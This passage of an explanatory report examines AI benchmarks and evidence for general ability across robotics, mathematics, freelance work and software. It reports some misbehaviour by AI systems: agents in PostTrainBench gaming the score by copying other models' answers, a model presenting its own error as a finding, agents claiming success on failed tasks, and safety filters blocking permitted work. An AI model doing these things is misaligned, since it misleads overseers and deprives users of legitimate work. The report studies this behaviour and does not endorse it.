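| Bladder (one of the six) | 0.497 | 0.803 |

Anyone who tested only the first 15 would conclude that the tiny model was better. On the other six, its own scores were highest where the new body part resembled one it had trained on. It had trained on the lower lobe of the right lung, for instance, but on nothing much like a bladder. We would expect this pattern from a system with limited transfer.

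MedSAM's steadier scores don't prove that it transfers better, because the millions of images it learned from may have included the six body parts, which were new to the tiny model. The tiny model also had some help, from one scan of each part with the correct outline marked.

A general model's loss to a specialised system would be stronger evidence against generality if the general model needed as many labelled examples as an untrained network to catch up, because that would mean nothing useful had carried over from pre-training. In the experiments with medical and retinal images, broad pre-training made new tasks much easier to learn, which suggests that something useful did carry over. But those tasks all involved classifying images, so they provide little evidence about transfer to very different activities.

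### Language models that control robots

Controlling a robot is very different from writing text, and until recently it was done by specialised systems. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models operated a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, making a chess move, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants.

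For each task, a model had five practice rounds and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Five rounds is very little practice, so the test partly measures how fast a model learns, but it doesn't measure how much robot control the developers had already included in training.

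The results were uneven. Astra succeeded every time with the piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt. But in 90 attempts, the models tested put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack between them, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. A person who could do the first three tasks would find the other two easy.

General models have made similar progress in controlling real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which a two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. The success rate was 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model could also unfold a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

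Language models now outrank specialised robot models on one index. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks into one rating. Every 400 points of lead multiplies a system's odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark by ten. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first, about 800 points ahead of π0, the best system in the index two years ago, so its odds of outscoring π0 are about 100 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 is second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

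Some of this skill probably comes from programming, because language models control robots by writing code. Across 21 language models, Playground found a correlation of 0.81 between rankings in coding and in robot control. But GPT-6.2 Astra was rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted. Playground suggests that developers have begun training models specifically for robots, although its public data can't confirm this. If so, the newest models' lead comes partly from training that covered robot control, and is weaker evidence of transfer than the earlier models' results.

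A model's performance also depends on how it is connected to the robot. Researchers at Anthropic found that the models they tested mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. In the second setup, the language model decides what to do, but a specialized system still handles the movement.

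Specialised systems may also keep an advantage in speed and cost. In one test with real robots, the best language model fully succeeded at the hardest tasks only one time in ten. Playground estimates that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. It calculates that these figures could fall to 3 minutes and $12 within a year if progress since September continues. However, that projection is based on only three months of progress, and most of the recent gain came from two models released eight days apart.

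## Performance outside benchmarks: research problems and paid work

Nearly all the tests described so far had an answer key, or at least a rule for deciding when a model had succeeded. Open research problems have no answer key, and in paid work a client or employer decides whether the result is good enough. In 2026, AI models solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems in mathematics, but they still failed most of the freelance projects and office tasks that researchers gave them.

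### Mathematics without an answer key

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, so the model solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model usually got a single prompt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro.

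A model can't solve an open problem by recalling the answer, but a problem that seems open may already have a published solution. Mentat's *The redemption proof* recounts that in October 2025 OpenAI claimed its model had solved ten of Paul Erdős's open problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the archive of those problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. In May 2026 Bloom put his name to a paper confirming that an OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a question Erdős posed in 1946.

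Even when a literature search rules out a published answer, a model may have combined published methods, because its training data includes solutions to thousands of related problems. Human mathematicians also combine known methods, and a correct new proof still requires choosing the right ones and making every step work. The results are therefore good evidence against the claim that models only repeat their training data. They are weaker evidence of transfer between fields, because developers train models heavily on mathematics.

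People did more of the work in some earlier projects. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge whose authors had found solutions themselves. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. That summer, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. People used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. The October release is better evidence in this respect because OpenAI gave the approximate number of attempts.

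The October results still need checking. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that some results have been verified more thoroughly than others, and that OpenAI warned of possible mistakes in those without a computer-checkable proof. Experts have to check the arguments in those results, while for the rest, people mainly have to confirm that the code states the intended theorem.

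Counting results also gives a minor lemma the same weight as a famous theorem. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort its own collection of unsolved problems by significance. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

### Ciphers that nobody had read

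In the autumn of 2026, people also used general-purpose models to solve historical ciphers. A model can't recall a cipher's solution from training if nobody has solved it before.

A decoded message largely confirms itself, for a reason that the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1949. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! possible keys, or about 2^88, so identifying the right one takes 88 bits of information. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because most strings of letters are not English. Each letter of the message therefore supplies about 3.2 bits towards finding the key, and the number of letters needed is about

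88 / 3.2 ≈ 28.

If a key turns a much longer message into readable English, it is almost certainly the right one. The same is true of more complicated ciphers, but they need more text.

A person can confirm the solution to a cipher they couldn't have solved themselves. People also chose which ciphers to attempt, and failed attempts seldom make the news, so the reported successes don't show how often models fail.

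### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, tested models on its own staff's work. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, began by giving AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them. Epoch AI proposed repeating such trials to see how quickly AI was improving at actual jobs.

In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart list five areas that the tasks covered: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

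Epoch AI scored the work against a rubric of requirements it would expect a human employee to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI could safely hand over a task at a score of 100%, but at 65% a manager would reject the work or send it back for revision.

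The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but put too much information in its chart, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

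Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements, so 65% does not mean AI is two-thirds of the way to automating the work. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design experiments that someone could carry out.

Epoch AI ran another trial in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the ECI. Hong reports that none of the six met the employee standard. A high ECI score therefore doesn't mean that a model can do this work unsupervised. But 11 tasks at one research organisation are too few to judge how AI would do in offices generally.

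### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work, using real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. That averages at least 25 hours and about $580 per project. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

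When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Some of the rise may be due to better test conditions. Each agent had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised its work, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

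A client may not notice at first that a model's work is poor. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. In another project, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier AI attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still below professional quality.

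Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests AI agents on professional tasks done on a computer. In June 2026 the best agents solved about a quarter of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved none of the tasks in the hardest tier, according to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*.

The research firm SemiAnalysis launched another difficult test, GDPx, on 1 November. It worked with 14 specialised data companies to prepare the test's 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

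These scores understate what the models can do. Safety filters sometimes stop them from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, and models normally get no partial credit on law and finance tasks. Kan and colleagues also publish a second ranking that leaves out the first three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. The main ranking is still useful to customers, because they get no work from a model that refuses a task.

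### Why a new theorem can be easier than an office task

OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of its mathematics problems, a smaller share than the 15.8% of freelance projects that Fable 5 automated. We can't compare the difficulty of the tasks directly, but each failure matters more in freelance work. A client who orders a ring needs that particular ring, whereas OpenAI could set aside more than 3,600 problems and still publish hundreds of new results.

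Setting failures aside is practical only if they are easy to recognise. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, but no similar program can decide whether a chart communicates clearly. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, found that AI tools had slowed developers down in a trial where many tasks took about an hour, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that took people about that long. METR (2025) suggested that this might be because models are much better at work that a program can evaluate. To investigate, it scored agents' code both by running tests and by having people review it against a rubric. Models have improved greatly since then, but the distinction between the two kinds of scoring still matters.

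The RLI team tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that could open and inspect files as a client would. The team adjusted the agent until its overall acceptance rate for earlier models matched that of the human evaluators, then used it to assess two newer models.

| Models | Projects that human evaluators accepted | Projects that the AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
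| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted more than twice as many projects as the human evaluators did. The Center for AI Safety attributes the errors to AI's weakness at operating professional software. For example, the judge would have needed to open the project and inspect the 3D model to discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom picture was fake. Newer judges may do better, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For now, a developer who used a judge like this one to reward a model in training would often reward work that a client would reject.

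Another difficulty in paid work is that clients often don't know everything they need to ask, whereas a mathematical problem usually states what a solution must prove. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax purposes. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But a good accountant would consider the answer incomplete, because it did not mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through or took longer than expected.

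Long tasks also give errors more chances to accumulate, as in the ten-step problems that can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. With 20 independent steps and 95% accuracy on each, an agent completes the task correctly only 36% of the time. An agent that caught and repaired half of its errors would succeed 60% of the time, and one that repaired four in five would succeed 82% of the time. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, Astra instead built a conclusion on its own mistake.

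Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes how often agents fail to notice their errors in tasks involving several business applications. In one analysis, agents using Claude Opus reported success on 72% of the tasks they failed, compared with 91% for Gemini and 84% for GPT-5.4. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4, so these percentages may not apply to current agents.

Accumulating errors don't explain all of the agents' failures. If they were the main problem, agents should do worse on projects that take people longer, but success rates on the RLI are flat or slightly higher for longer projects. How long a project takes a person is a poor measure of how difficult it is for AI. Models need only minutes for some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music.

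The final obstacle is that partly finished work may be of little use. A model with a 65% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, and some matter more than others, but a model can still do most of a task well and almost never finish it acceptably. A modest improvement on each requirement could therefore make it much more useful.

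### "Jagged AGI"

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks possible on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most complete jobs. He calls the model "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

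Mollick tried the model on very different kinds of work. From a single prompt, it turned a small USB keyboard into a games console. It worked out how to control the keys by reading the code of two existing apps. When he asked it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had submitted the plan at the end of a semester, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

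The model also recreated a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but dull, and its next looked like a children's game. Its interpretations of the poems' rhythm and wording did not draw on what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but Mollick had to point out every one.

The first version of the course would probably have failed under Epoch AI's rules, which allowed one attempt and no feedback. With a few comments from an editor, Fable produced a version that Mollick thought would have taken people months. It is useful to measure ability both with and without feedback. An employer who wants to replace a worker needs the model to succeed without help, but a worker who wants to save time can supply the judgement it lacks.

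Mollick chose and judged these tasks alone, so they are better evidence of what Fable can do than of how reliably it does it. The range is nevertheless impressive for one model. Someone who sees foundation models as very large narrow systems could reply that the remaining weaknesses, in taste and judgement, are in areas where developers find it hardest to build exercises that a program can score. But progress has not been limited to work that a program can score. Newer models also made smoother animations and more accurate floor plans in the RLI, though evaluators still found most projects unacceptable.

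### How the choice of tasks affects the evidence

Published research results likely overstate how well models would do on a typical research problem. OpenAI chose which problems to give its model, and someone has usually already stated a problem precisely if it fits in a single prompt. Much of a researcher's work is finding a worthwhile question and stating it clearly, which these results don't measure.

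Tests of paid work are often biased in the other direction, toward hard tasks, because a test that models already pass is of little use for comparing them. Kan and colleagues call difficulty GDPx's most notable feature. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be valuable, rather than trying to represent the whole economy.

Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Adding a task with a perfect score to eleven tasks that average 65% would raise the average only to about 68%, but the results would then include a part of the job that models can already do. If researchers keep removing the tasks that models master, models could keep failing the test while taking over more of the job.

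Other choices make paid work look easier than it is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the RLI and two similar tests, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to go along with greater usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. In a freelance project, the client has already separated the work from everything else and described it to a stranger. Employees often have to decide what needs doing, so even a perfect score on such projects would not mean that AI could take over a whole job.

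## How a benchmark simplifies the problem it stands for

Even a test made from real freelance projects leaves out much of a job, and most benchmarks leave out far more. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of choices researchers make to turn an ability into a score. They start with a phenomenon, the ability they want to measure. They choose a task to represent it, collect a sample of items, score the answers with a metric, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

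Freiesleben and Zezulka express the last step as a piece of logic:

*M* ∧ *A* → *I*

Here *M* is the measured score, *A* the assumptions that connect it to the phenomenon, and *I* the inference someone wants to draw. A benchmark supplies only *M*. To establish construct validity, researchers have to state those assumptions and look for evidence that they hold.

### From a live software project to a score

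Suppose a user reports that a Python library crashes when given an empty table. In a live project, developers ask how to reproduce the crash, discuss whether it is a bug, and look for a fix that won't break other code. One of them writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, may ask for several revisions before accepting the patch.

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark for AI programmers, turns such events into test items. It contains 500 faults that people had already repaired in 12 popular Python projects. For each fault, a model receives a copy of the code from before the repair and the text of the original report, called an issue. The model writes a patch, and hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that other parts of the program still work. The score is the share of faults for which the patch passes these tests.

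In this task, the model can't ask the user a question, nobody else changes the code while it works, and it doesn't have to decide whether the fault is worth repairing. Software engineers also design new features and reorganise old code, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

The sample narrows the problem further. Every fault in it has a written report, an accepted repair and tests, so faults that nobody could repair are missing. It also leaves out companies' private code and every programming language except Python. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

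A patch may pass the hidden tests and still be hard to read, or break something the tests don't check. The tests may also reject a patch that works. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that tests had rejected working patches in many of the tasks that models failed most often.

The headline gives a single percentage and usually omits the test conditions that produced it. The Decoder describes an analysis in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, depending on the settings. Scores varied more on SWE-bench Verified, where they also depend on the software the model uses to read and edit files.

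### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

METR (2026) studied how well passing the hidden tests predicts whether a project would use a patch. Four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 of the original human repairs, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Most of the AI patches had passed the tests.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human repairs, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models' scores from maintainers were on average 24 points lower than their test scores, and the gap was 35 points without the adjustment.

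Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Other patches broke code elsewhere or failed to repair the fault. An untidy patch may still show that a model can find and repair a fault, but a patch that leaves the fault in place shows that the tests missed something essential. Maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 of the faults and found only one fault for which the tests had rejected a valid patch, so the tests were rarely too strict in this sample.

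METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

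METR found weak evidence that the gap between scores from the tests and scores from maintainers was growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster. When METR counted only models that were the best at their release, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The gap itself is much better established, so a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean that a model can resolve 60% of a project's faults without help.

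### Why no finite test covers everything

SWE-bench Verified at least represents a recognisable activity. Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised benchmarks presented as measures of something much broader, such as language or visual understanding, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They compared these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots and a hall for tall things, but the last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

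They argue, roughly, that any benchmark is a finite collection that particular people made from the material available to them. For a well-defined task, such as transcribing speech, researchers can check how well the collection represents the task. A general ability has no such boundaries, so researchers have nothing definite to compare the collection with, and a larger collection doesn't solve that problem.

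GLUE, a set of English-language tasks that helped establish BERT's reputation, is one example. Its creators asked colleagues to suggest tasks, received 30 suggestions, and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing problems or complicated formats. The remaining tasks were ones researchers found interesting and could use, and no theory of language understanding guided the selection.

Their other main example is ImageNet. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Another group found that image searches in Hindi would have returned very different pictures of things like weddings and spices.

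Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand interviews because they know whom they want to describe and can choose people at random. A benchmark's tasks can't be chosen this way, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks to draw from. Dhar and colleagues' definition of generality has the same difficulty.

Averaging scores across tasks treats a point gained on one as equal to a point gained on another, even when mistakes on one are more dangerous. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

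The argument weakens a claim such as "this model understands language because it scored 90% on GLUE", but it doesn't show that the model lacks general ability. A low score on a finite test can't prove that a model is narrow either. Evidence from many tests is stronger if different people designed them for different purposes, and factor analysis can help show how much the tests have in common. Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for well-defined tasks and investigate broader abilities in other ways, such as studying a model's errors or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

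### What audits of benchmarks have found

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark creators provide evidence for their claims. They searched more than 46,000 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, then had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
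| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Chose items only because they were easily available | 12.3% |

The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that offered only an argument that their design reflected what users want. Nearly half of the definitions were also of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. But a benchmark can be valid even if its creators published no evidence of this. Two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

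Easily available questions can be misleading even when they are good. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on AIME therefore doesn't show how well a model handles larger numbers. The required format can also distort a score. Bean, Hafner and colleagues warn in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* that a model that is bad at writing JSON, a common data format, could appear incapable of many unrelated tasks.

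The lack of statistics matters because many leaderboard differences are small. A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error, the typical variation due to chance, of about 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of one point is weak evidence that a model is better. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) cites an analysis of the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified that found no statistically reliable difference between any entry and the one directly below it.

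*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 studies that criticised benchmarks. It sorts the problems into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and deliberate gaming of results. The team started from Raji and colleagues' paper, followed citations in both directions, and excluded most papers that simply introduced a benchmark. The review is therefore a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but it can't show how often each problem occurs. It matters outside research because the European Union's AI Act relies on benchmarks to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

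Epoch AI has begun to judge individual benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* announced its Benchmark Reviews on 8 October 2026, and Mantell and Stewart reported the next results two weeks later. Epoch AI graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", but couldn't reach a verdict on four others because their creators had published too little information. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but outsiders can't check a benchmark whose creators don't explain how it works.

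Akhtar and colleagues studied a different weakness, saturation, in 60 text benchmarks. They measured whether the top five models were still distinguishable:

*S* = e^(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

- *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models.
- *SE* is the standard error of the difference between them.
- *S* is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with the error.

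They called saturation high if *S* was at least 0.7, which was true of 29 of the 60 benchmarks. For 14 of them, *S* was at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on how the error is calculated. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 400 questions. *S* is 0.95 (very high saturation) with 20 effective questions, but 0.38 (moderate) with all 400. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their ranking by saturation was similar. We can therefore be more confident in the ranking than in the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

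Older and smaller benchmarks tended to be more saturated. The link with size comes partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller error and so a lower *S*. Keeping test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs private. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, because if every leading model scores almost perfectly on a valid test, the models may simply have mastered the task.

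### How the choice of questions changes the ranking

Suppose model A answers 80% of science questions and 60% of arts questions correctly, while model B answers 70% and 75%. On a test that is three-quarters science, A wins by 75% to 71%. On a test that is three-quarters arts, B wins by 74% to 65%. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions, which the benchmark's designers choose.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) found the same effect in real benchmarks. It introduces BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, sorted by subject and by the skill they require. Among 15 openly available models, 29.5% of pairs ranked in one order on science questions and in the opposite order on questions about art and sports. The researchers also drew sets of 1,000 English questions in four ways, two of which copied the mix of subjects in existing benchmarks. A model's average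 score varied by 3.4 points between the four, more than many gaps between models on leaderboards.

A benchmark's name is often a poor guide to the subjects it covers. In the English part of BenchHub, 65.1% of questions fell outside their benchmark's stated subjects. This figure is approximate because an AI model assigned the subjects, and it was right about 87% of the time in tests. More than half of the English MMLU covers the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of its Korean counterpart covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A model that does worse on the Korean version may therefore be weaker in Korean, weaker in those subjects, or both.

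Creators often make a benchmark harder by removing questions that current models answer correctly. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 explains how this can create an illusion of progress. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and the benchmark's creators keep only the 30% it missed, so it scores 0% on the new version. If the mistakes were pure bad luck, another model of the same ability would score 70%. Real mistakes are partly due to difficulty, so the false gain would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

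Li measured a related effect when the results of several models determine which questions to keep. Suppose there are eight models, and a question stays only if fewer than half of them solve it. One model's result matters only when exactly three of the other seven solve the question. The question is then removed if the eighth model solves it and kept if it doesn't. Taking part can therefore never raise a model's score, because its result can only remove questions it got right or keep questions it got wrong.

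To estimate the penalty, Li simulated many such votes using models' past answers to BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Voting lowered a model's score by 4.07 points when eight models took part, but by only 0.39 when 96 did. When one family of models had half of the eight votes, the family's other members also lost about 0.7 points, compared with a more varied panel. Models released later avoid the penalty for voting, so they can look better than an equally able older model that helped build the test.

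### How PostTrainBench came to reward copying

A benchmark can also have an easier route to a high score than its creators intended. shash42 argues that a benchmark really measures "the simplest way to improve scores on it". For example, MMMU Pro is meant to test understanding of images, but at least half of its questions can be answered correctly without them. Such a shortcut matters little if no model uses it, but developers and training algorithms tend to find shortcuts once people care about the score.

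PostTrainBench is meant to measure progress towards AI that can automate AI research and so improve itself. An AI agent has ten hours, one powerful graphics chip and access to the web, and must post-train small language models (1 to 4 billion parameters) to do better on a particular test.

Reinforcement learning is hard to do well with so little time and computing power. Some of the tests need a second model to judge answers during training, and fitting both models on one chip is difficult. The agent can't pay for access to a judge elsewhere either, because the benchmark doesn't give it an account. The easiest solution is to look online for answers and reasoning that a stronger model has already written, and train the small model to imitate them.

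According to shash42, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, the two best agents on PostTrainBench when the post appeared, copied other models' answers in most of their runs. Much of an agent's success therefore depended on identifying a strong, recent model to copy. This skill is useful, and developers also train small models by imitation. But a company trying to improve the best model in the world has no stronger model to imitate, so a high score is weak evidence of the ability the benchmark was built to measure. A version that banned other models' answers would show how much of the score comes from copying.

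### Why rankings can survive simplification

Simplification also has large benefits, because hidden tests can apply the same standard to every patch, cheaply and as often as researchers like. In METR's study, maintainers covered only 95 of the 500 faults and often rejected repairs that their own projects had once accepted. Without a simplified task, researchers would have far fewer comparisons, and noisier ones.

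The best evidence for benchmarks is that models' rankings often hold up better than their scores. Recht and colleagues showed this in 2019 by recreating the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled pictures. The classifiers kept their ranking on the new pictures even though their accuracy did not carry over. *Position* (2025), which criticises the use of human tests for AI, acknowledges that many later studies found similarly stable rankings under other changes to the data. It also describes the machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt's view that stable rankings helped make benchmarks a driving force in the field. But Hardt also considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

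Two recent benchmarks of AI agents fit this pattern. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), 25 entries ranked in much the same order on withheld tasks as on public ones. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.87. If there were no ties, about 93% of pairs were in the same order.

*K-Bench* (2026) had three AI judges score nine models on requests from scientists. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order but disagreed about how good the work was. Two judges gave two models an average of at least 8 on the scoring scale, while the third gave no model an average that high. These results could therefore help someone choose between the models, but not decide whether any of them was good enough.

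Li's results also support the defence, at least partly. On SWE-bench Verified and two other programming benchmarks selected from larger ones, Li could not establish that the selection had reversed the ranking of any two models. Rankings did change on the questions that MMLU-Pro kept from MMLU after a vote by eight models, four of them Llama-2 models. Most of the changes involved models that scored close to chance or were descended from the Llama-2 models.

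A benchmark's rankings are less reliable when it leaves out something on which models differ. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models at code quality, which hidden tests don't measure. If every model wrote equally untidy code, all their scores would be too high, but the ranking could still be correct.

A correct ranking also does little to settle the dispute about generality, because both sides expect newer and larger models to outrank older ones. They disagree about how well those models do on tasks unlike any they were trained on, and to resolve that we need to know the models' level of performance as well as their rank.

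*Position* cites research suggesting that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data. That condition was reasonable to assume for image classifiers that used the standard ImageNet training set, but not for foundation models, because each company chooses its own data and one may have prepared for a benchmark that another ignored.

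## How benchmarks enter training and change what models learn

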